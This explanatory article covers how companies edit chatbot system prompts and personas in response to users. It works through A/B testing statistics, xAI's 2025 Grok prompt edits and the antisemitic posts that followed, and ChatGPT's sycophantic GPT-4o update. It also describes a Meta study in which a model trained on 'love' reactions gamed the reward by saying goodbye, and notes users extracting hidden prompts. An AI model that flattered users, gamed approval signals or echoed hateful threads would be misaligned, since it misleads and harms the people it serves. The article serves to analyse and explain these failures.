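# Changing a chatbot's system prompt and persona in response to live users

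## How a chatbot can be changed without retraining

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, run on a large language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation. The output depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the text that goes in. The user types only part of that text. The company that runs the chatbot places a system prompt before the first message, with standing instructions about what the chatbot is for, what it should refuse and how it should sound. The chatbot's persona is the character, tone and manner that those instructions call for.

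A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and learn within a day or two how users respond. If it repeatedly keeps the edits users like and drops the rest, it is optimising the chatbot for favourable reactions without changing its weights. Websites have tuned their headlines and buttons this way for years, but a sentence in a system prompt has much broader effects than a button because it applies to every conversation, including those on subjects its writers didn't anticipate.

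### What reaches the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines the input to a model as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. In the October 2025 edition, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. When messages conflict, a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks a user message. Outside OpenAI's documents, system and developer messages are both often called the system prompt. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the other messages exist.

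Consumer products add more text through presets and custom instructions. A preset is a ready-made persona that the user picks from a menu, such as "Friendly" or "Cynical" in ChatGPT. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and users' views of them, classes presets as prompt-based controls that sit low in the hierarchy, below instructions the user can neither see nor change. Custom instructions are the user's own standing requests. ChatGPT applies them immediately to all chats, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans.

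Memory can change a chatbot's replies without anyone writing text for that purpose. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it selects whatever seems relevant to the reply. Earlier versions saved notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a process that compiles material from the chat history in the background. These layers can conflict. For example, OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious answers may make the traits of a playful preset less visible. The model may therefore receive quite different text from two people who ask the same question under the same system prompt, and an edit to that prompt that suits one of them may not suit the other.

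Adding a single sentence to a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers. Suppose a supermarket runs a cooking assistant with the system prompt "Help customers with cooking questions. Answer in two sentences." A customer asks why a loaf came out dense. The assistant replies that the dough probably rose for too short a time, and that in a cold kitchen it may need two hours to double in size. Someone on the team then adds the sentence "Begin by praising something the customer did well." When the next customer asks about a dense loaf, the assistant says that baking bread at home is a fine achievement, and that a longer rise might help. The compliment takes up one of the two sentences, and the answer no longer mentions the two hours. A customer who asks whether chicken that is pink in the middle is safe to eat now gets a compliment before the warning.

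Changing the system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model calculates each piece of its reply from the weights and all the text so far, so a sentence added to the prompt changes the probabilities of possible replies in every conversation that contains it. If the sentence is deleted, new conversations start as they would have before it was added. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, that the company updates it periodically, and that the updates do not apply to the API, which programmers use to call the model directly. After an update, an app user and a programmer can therefore get different answers from the same weights.

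The added sentence works because training has already taught the model to follow instructions, and a prompt can only draw on abilities that the weights support. OpenAI tells users that changing ChatGPT's personality affects only how it communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules apply. That fairly describes the intention, but the dense loaf example suggests that manner and substance are harder to separate in practice, at least when a short reply has limited room for both.

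### The selection loop

Editing becomes optimisation when it forms a cycle. Someone changes the prompt or persona, and the new version, the candidate, goes to all users at once or to a random share of them. Users react by coming back or staying away, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or writing angry posts. Someone then keeps the candidate or drops it in favour of the incumbent, the prompt already in use. The next change starts from whichever version was kept.

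This cycle can work without anyone understanding why a candidate did well. If users return more often when the chatbot praises them, prompts that produce praise will tend to survive, even if nobody wanted a flattering chatbot. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training models, is similar, but it scores the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle described here is an outer loop, meaning a selection process that acts on the whole system from outside. There is a small experimental literature on outer loops.

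Real loops differ a good deal, and five features make them comparable:

- Cycle time is how long one round takes, from the edit to the decision.
- The number of candidates may be one edit against the incumbent or dozens in parallel. Software can write them too, as in the automated prompt search behind the mental-health chatbot Ash.
- The signal is the user reaction that counts. It may be a measured quantity, such as ratings or next-day retention (the share of users who come back the day after using the product), or it may simply be complaints.
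- The selector is whoever or whatever makes the choice: an executive, a product team, or a rule in a program.
- A gate is a check that a candidate must pass whatever its score on the main measure.

Complaints are hard to interpret because they come from people annoyed enough to write, and without a comparison group they don't show how many other users were satisfied. But they can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. When users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began to report worse answers in early 2026, the company at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, according to its post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The post credits users' reports with finding the faults in the end, after internal use and tests had failed to reproduce them.

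Measured signals, by contrast, are precise, but they measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. People may return to a chatbot because it helped them, because it flattered them, or because yesterday's answer failed and they have to ask again. Next-day retention counts all three alike. Selecting for a proxy favours changes that raise it, even when they don't benefit users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states an intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but a count of minutes can't distinguish beneficial time from the rest.

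Gates are meant to limit that damage. A candidate that fails a gate is rejected however high its other scores are, whereas in a weighted average high scores can make up for a low one. Some tests that look like gates don't meet this standard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a ChatGPT update was too flattering, describes safety evaluations that could block a launch, but adds that the company used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Gates also miss problems that their designers didn't think to test for.

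### Prompt edits and retraining compared

Retraining means any change to the weights, and it is a substantial project for a large product. OpenAI said it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, by fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by people or other models, then applying reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals. Teams tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate. The company released five major updates in about a year. Editing a prompt requires only someone who can write the new text and has permission to deploy it. Neumann and colleagues call such edits instant compared with retraining or changing code.

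Changing a system prompt is faster than replacing a model, and the difference is clearest in emergencies. When OpenAI decided on a Sunday in April 2025 that its new model was misbehaving, it changed the system prompt that night. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

Retraining can be fast, though. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has built a system that turns users' interactions with its coding model into training data and can produce a new checkpoint, a saved state of the weights, every five hours. For its code-completion model, Cursor said that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which it called fast for the industry. That speed depends on software built specifically to record user behaviour, feed it into training and deploy the result. A company can change a system prompt just as quickly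 with a text editor, so I don't expect many to build such a pipeline when editing the prompt is enough.

A prompt change is also easier to reverse. Restoring the old text restores the old behaviour for new conversations, and a team can remove one line and leave the others. A company that has kept its old weights can also go back to them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. But going back to old weights undoes all the changes in the new version, good and bad. Neither kind of reversal undoes what has already happened to users, and in a conversation that is still open, the earlier replies remain part of the text that the model works from.

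Retraining and system prompt changes differ most in how they are tested. OpenAI says a retrained model went through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a small experiment on live users. For system prompts, Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report any systematic evaluation and seem to rely on ad hoc methods. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about what companies do privately, and at least one company has described its testing. Anthropic tested a new line in Claude Code's prompt for several weeks before shipping it in April 2026, then withdrew it four days later, when broader tests showed that it did harm. The company now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to that prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

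### What an A/B test can show in two days

The usual way to measure users' reactions is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of the chatbot and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their results comes from the versions or from chance. It is easy to calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

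Suppose 10,000 users get the incumbent prompt and 10,000 get a candidate. The next day 40% of the first group come back, and 41% of the second. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray through chance alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. The one-point gain is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Two identical prompts would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. The usual 95% interval for the true effect runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4.

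A team that must choose in two days can do little better than this. Next-day retention takes two days to observe, so the team can test only one day's intake of users and learns nothing about how the candidate performs over a month. The test is also unlikely to give a clear answer. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024), which explains power by simulating thousands of experiments, gives an example with 76% power, where the test misses a real effect about one time in four. In the retention example, if the true gain is exactly one point, the power at the conventional 5% threshold is only about 30%. Raising it to 80% would take about 38,000 users per version.

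The team could ship whichever version is ahead. This is a sensible rule if both versions are harmless and switching has no drawbacks, because it will adopt a candidate that is truly one point better more than nine times in ten. However, it will also adopt a candidate that is truly half a point worse nearly one time in four. False winners become more common as the team tries more candidates. In ten separate tests of edits that have no effect, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will show a gain of a point or more.

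Winning prompts also tend to look better than they are. In the example, a result passes the 5% threshold only if the observed gain is at least about 1.4 points, so a true one-point gain can pass only if the test overstates it. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes this "winner's curse" in medicine and cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who simulated a study with 6% power. Its significant results exaggerated the true effect nearly tenfold on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. A team that adds up the gains from a year of winning prompts will probably get a larger total than its retention figures show.

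Despite this noise, choosing the leading version in every round still tends to raise retention over many rounds, even if the evidence for each choice is weak. For the largest services, the noise nearly disappears. With a million users per version, the standard error falls to 0.07 points, so a one-point gain is almost certainly real. The team then knows that the new prompt brings more people back the next day, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the prompt benefits them.

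## Grok's prompt edits in response to complaints

Elon Musk owns both xAI, the company behind Grok, and the social network X. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and Grok replies publicly. Complaints about its answers are also public, and Musk regularly joins in. Outsiders can therefore sometimes trace a case from a complaint to a promised fix, an edit to the system prompt, and a different answer.

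### Edits that staff made on their own

The earliest case in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) dates from February 2025. When users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied that an employee had made the change thinking it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

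A more serious case followed at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to direct its response on a political topic. Grok received the new text with every question, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, in answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply did not mention baseball.

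In the same week, Grok posted that it was "skeptical" of the historical figures for how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. It later blamed a programming error, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, so it is unclear whether the same edit was responsible.

xAI called the May 14 change unauthorised. It already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person had got round it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company did not name the person. It promised new measures so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and it began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where each change carries a date. The first remedy controls who may change the prompt, which is different from testing what a change does. The second let outsiders reconstruct much of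 what happened in July.

### From "parroting legacy media" to "politically incorrect"

In June 2025, Grok told a user that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Another user complained that Grok was too progressive. Musk agreed, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports.

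On June 21, Musk asked people on X to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements, which he meant to use for training. Czopek found replies claiming that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths and that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real. Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and over that holiday weekend two new instructions appeared in Grok's published prompt. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

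Sources differ slightly on when the second instruction was added. The Decoder reports that it was in place by Sunday, July 6, while *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the edit to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI. Hansen saw it as a stronger version of an existing instruction. A prompt from about two months earlier had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Users quickly noticed the difference. One reported that Grok had said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

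xAI then edited the prompt every few days. The table draws on xAI's statement about the July incident (reposted on the site *groks instructies*), The Decoder, and the changes to the X bot's prompt that Neumann and colleagues excerpt.

| Date in July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| By July 6 | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" and media-bias lines |
| July 7, about 11 PM Pacific | A code change adds an old set of instructions to the X bot's prompt, outside the published text |
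| July 8, about 3:13 PM Pacific | xAI switches the bot off on X, and later deletes the old instructions |
| July 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line |
| July 11 | xAI tells Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" |
| July 12 | xAI adds a new permission: "Your response can be politically incorrect", if well substantiated |
| July 15 | xAI deletes a line about dry humour and vulgarity, and tells Grok to ignore the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and "past Grok" |

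News reports disagree about whether xAI removed the permission on July 15. Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that it did, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the permission was still in the published prompt. Both could be right if xAI dropped the July 12 wording and returned to an older prompt that contained the July 6 wording, which is roughly how The Decoder describes the edit.

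The bot on X and the Grok app also had separate prompts, so a line could be in one but not the other. On July 11 the programmer Simon Willison found the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt of Grok 4, which Musk had launched two days earlier. This surprised him because xAI had just removed the line from Grok 3's prompt. He extracted the text by asking for it (Willison, 2025, *Grok*).

### What caused the posts of July 8

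The posts that led xAI to switch off the bot were openly antisemitic. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". Grok replied with a remark about people with Jewish surnames and the phrase "every damn time", from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, it described round-ups and camps with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

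The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late that Friday, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI blamed an update, made on the night of July 7, to a program that prepares the bot's input before the model receives it. According to xAI, the update restored old code that the company no longer intended to use, and this code added eleven old instructions to the prompt. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model.

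Staff looked for the harmful instructions by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. They blamed three passages. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and to reflect them. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". A bot on X receives earlier posts in the thread as part of its input, so the instruction to match their tone probably led Grok to imitate hateful threads. xAI concluded that the passages led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases to make a response engaging. This could happen without anyone measuring engagement, because the prompt set it as a goal.

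Several facts support this account. The posts appeared within the 16 hours, and xAI said that no other service using its models had the problem. xAI also reran simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts and reported that deleting the old instructions resolved the issue. The explanation that Grok was echoing hostile posts fits the Steinberg case reasonably well, but it fits less well with Engadget's observation that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted.

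The published edit may also be to blame, given its timing and wording. About two days before the posts, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and users had attributed a political tilt to that edit. The old instruction about offending people who are politically correct is much the same, and Grok presumably had both during the 16 hours. xAI identified the lines it blamed but published no results from the ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions would have led to the same posts without the newer one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the whole affair to Musk's efforts to build his political views into the model.

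xAI first responded by deleting the published line, which suggests that staff suspected it. After the ablations they restored a version of it, which suggests that they had cleared it or that Musk wanted it back. Complaints over the next few days were mostly about other matters, so the permission alone was probably not enough to produce posts like those of July 8. This is weak evidence, though, because xAI had changed several other lines by then. In a revised prompt, xAI told Grok to assume bias in X users as well as the media, and to demand "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for politically incorrect statements.

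Willison (2025) quotes a different objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone because, he argued, a tweak to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the edit set off the behaviour, his comparison suggests that xAI had trained the model with looser safety standards. Bicking offered no experiment, and his claim about other models is probably too absolute. But a chatbot's replies depend on its weights as well as its prompt, so xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is true only of where the change was made. Most likely, the old instructions triggered the posts, the published permission may have helped, and the model's training did too little to prevent them.

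Neither of the remedies from May caught the problem. The old lines entered through a change to other code, so a reviewer checking edits to the prompt file would have seen nothing unusual, and the lines were also missing from the text on GitHub. xAI said it evaluates each new model before connecting it to the bot, then tests the combination, including the prompt, "against the distribution of personas on X". It did not say whether the July 7 update went through any of these tests. After the incident, it announced more monitoring and more checks before release but gave no details.

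### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the New York Times published *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, an analysis of how successive system prompts had affected Grok's politics. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put the same questions to Grok repeatedly through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used earlier. The analysis covered thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

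One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Musk had complained in June about an answer on this subject, and the edit produced an answer closer to what he wanted.

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update just after the July 8 posts shifted the answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. When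 asked how many genders there are, for example, Grok answered "potentially infinite" on July 8, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered two. Later edits brought Grok back closer to neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

The reporters also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests that the public bot's slant came mainly from the instructions, since a slant from training should have shown up without them.

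The design mostly isolates the effect of the prompt by calling one model with different prompts. Someone who compared the live bot's answers on July 8 and July 11 couldn't tell whether a difference came from the edits, from the arrival of Grok 4 in between, or from what Grok found when it searched X that day. The swing to the left and back is especially convincing, because a gradual change in the model or the news would be unlikely to reverse on the same dates as the edits.

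The overall count is less convincing than it sounds. More than half of 41 questions could mean as few as 21, and about a third is roughly 14. If a new prompt moved each of those 35 answers left or right at random, with equal probability, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time. So if the figure was close to 21, the count alone is weak evidence that Grok moved right overall. The pattern by subject is stronger evidence. Telling Grok to be politically incorrect and to distrust the media moved its answers in different directions on different subjects, and heise notes that the gap between subjects grew. The edits could get Musk the answer he wanted about political violence, but they may also have moved Grok further from what he wanted on abortion.

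This kind of test compares whole prompts, so it can't isolate the effect of one line when several changed together. This one used prompts that xAI had published, so it couldn't recreate the July 8 bot, with its hidden instructions and hostile threads. Survey questions are also asked alone and in neutral wording, while people on X often tag Grok in the middle of an argument. The results also don't show why xAI made an edit or whether users liked the outcome.

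### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's launch, several users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. No line in its prompt explained this behavior. Willison reproduced it on his first attempt, when he asked Grok for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log of its reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

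AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed Grok's habit of searching for Musk's views with a question about colonising Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) points out that a question about the best type of mango produced no such search.

Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions* reports that the news site TechCrunch raised the possibility that xAI had designed Grok 4 to agree with its owner. Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended. The prompt he extracted called for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties" on controversial questions and did not mention Musk. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant whenever a user asked for its own. The effect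 of rewording the question supported this guess. When he asked which side "one" should support, instead of which side Grok supported, the model ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides.

xAI's explanation a few days later was nearly the same. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. This is the company's account of its own product, but it agrees with what Willison had worked out from the logs before xAI commented.

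By July 13, xAI had stated in Grok's system prompt that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On July 15 it added the line requiring answers to come from Grok's own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI evidently regarded the prompt as a stopgap, since the tendency remained in the model's weights.

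A second fault came from web search. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it does not have, it searched the internet, found viral jokes about July 8, and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI had already removed the instructions that caused the original mistake, but posts about it still appeared in search results. xAI then told Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about its own identity and that it should avoid searching in such cases. Willison (2025) records that xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction, presumably because users could still get round it by requesting a search.

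### Who did the selecting

Users on X complained, Musk took up some of the complaints, and staff edited the prompt. The company appears to have tried one prompt at a time on all of the bot's users. No public record connects any of the edits to a retention figure, a rating or an A/B test. xAI said that feedback from X users was "a significant help to monitoring", and users did find the faults of February, May and July. But xAI couldn't tell from such complaints whether a typical user preferred one prompt to another.

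Musk's own reactions apparently counted for more than anyone else's. New England Public Media (2025), introducing an interview with one of the Times reporters, recounts that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". The difference probably wasn't due to chance, as it was with the two replies about Israel, because the new answer closely matches a concern Musk often raises. His part in each edit is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that it was uncertain whether he was driving the changes at all, and staff made the February and May edits without approval.

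xAI responded to some complaints faster than others. Musk's annoyance in June led to a new prompt within weeks, whereas Grok's searches for his opinions led to one in about four days. After the antisemitic posts, xAI deleted a line almost at once and restored a version of it three days later. If xAI had been choosing edits by one fixed measure, such a fast reversal would be unlikely unless the measure was very noisy, so the standard itself seems to have changed. xAI chose edits that made Grok bolder when the pressing complaint was that it was too progressive, and edits that restrained it when the complaint was that it praised Hitler. The permission to be "politically incorrect" survived these reversals in one wording or another, while the tolerance of vulgarity lasted only days.

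### Grok in 2026

Later changes are harder to follow from outside the company. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reported that someone had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok in autumn 2025 to rank Musk above athletes and historical figures. Some of the evidence for 2026 comes from people who extract prompts without the company's help. The unofficial collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes instructions for Grok 4.2 with several "personality variations", which suggest that the company was by then maintaining different personalities for one model, apart from its companion characters. However, an extracted prompt shows only the text that Grok received at one moment, without the dated sequence of edits that made it possible to reconstruct the July 2025 changes.

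The company has also changed its name twice. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, where it became SpaceXAI. In October 2026 he said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) uses the new name, although the legal entity is still SpaceXAI LLC. The models have changed too. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a new version in September. A prompt that worked well with Grok 3 may have different effects on a model with different training, so the results of the Times test may not apply to newer versions.

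In October Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He said the rule for choosing between them was "Whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). SpaceXSI presumably can't retrain Claude. If it wants Claude's answers to sound like Grok, it will have to rely mostly on instructions, and it won't be able to follow a quick prompt patch with a fix to the model, as it planned to do in July 2025. If Bicking was right about other companies' models, those instructions will also be less able to make the answers extreme.

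## ChatGPT's flattery episode of April 2025 and its emergency prompt edit

OpenAI used a prompt edit as a stopgap for ChatGPT three months before xAI patched Grok's prompt and promised a fix to the model. Retraining had caused ChatGPT's fault, and the edit was only the quickest remedy. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later spoke to more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times report, which appeared elsewhere as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

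### The update that won its tests

On April 24, OpenAI began releasing a retrained version of GPT-4o, and all users had it by the next day. They soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". It praised another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions, for clear thinking and self-trust, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

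OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer post on May 2 explained how that feedback had changed the model's weights. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment to separate their effects.

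Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o long before April. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, says OpenAI used a method called "local user preference optimization" to train the model on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

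For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on a small share of users. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI said that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never entered the formal review, but the employees' account makes the warning sound clearer. OpenAI had a reason to make it sound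 vague, and employees who spoke after the failure may have remembered it as clearer than it was.

According to both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. In its posts, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the A/B test measures, but doesn't mention return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. They don't show how much it influenced this decision compared with the other measures.

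User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the choice between the finished candidates. An A/B test is best at catching training errors when it measures something the training didn't target. This one measured much the same thing, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. HH's win is unlikely to have been due to chance, because the service had 500 million weekly users.

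OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its own Model Spec required models to avoid it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

### "Love" reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, isolated the effect of training a chatbot to win user approval. The researchers used the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, then used it to retrain a version of Meta's Llama model. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on that prediction: zero for the baseline, 0.1 for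 the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

The team then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. Love reactions per million replies rose from 1,000 with the baseline to about 1,100 with the moderate version (up 9.7%) and 1,280 with the aggressive one (up 28%). The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the moderate version and 16% with the aggressive one.

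The aggressive version also gamed the reward by saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8%, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, but a chatbot can also collect hearts by ending conversations early, without giving users a reason to return.

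The 28% gain is very unlikely to be noise. The 9.7% gain is less certain, as its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval treats every prompt as independent, but the team randomised users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by about a sixth, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

The study supports OpenAI's diagnosis because it shows that rewarding approval can change a model's manner even when other rewards remain in place. It doesn't measure sycophancy directly, since a cheerful reply can still correct a user's mistake. It also doesn't show how much a prompt edit could change a model's manner in the same way. Meta's experiment and OpenAI's update both changed the model's weights, while OpenAI's emergency remedy was a prompt edit.

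### The edit of Sunday night

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, watched early usage for two days, and changed the system prompt late Sunday night. By 11:52 AM Pacific time on Monday, someone had extracted the new text and saved it beside the old in CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), part of a public collection of leaked prompts. The edit reached users roughly a day and a half before OpenAI finished the 24-hour rollback it began on Monday. OpenAI took longer to notice the problem and decide to act than to carry out either fix.

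Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts, using text extracted by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. The main differences were in the instructions on tone:

| Subject | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" | "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" |
| Attitude to the user | Adapt to the user's preferences and show "genuine curiosity" | "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
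| Standard to uphold | None stated in this passage | Professionalism and "grounded honesty" |
| Follow-up question | A "very simple" one, when natural | A "general" one, when natural |

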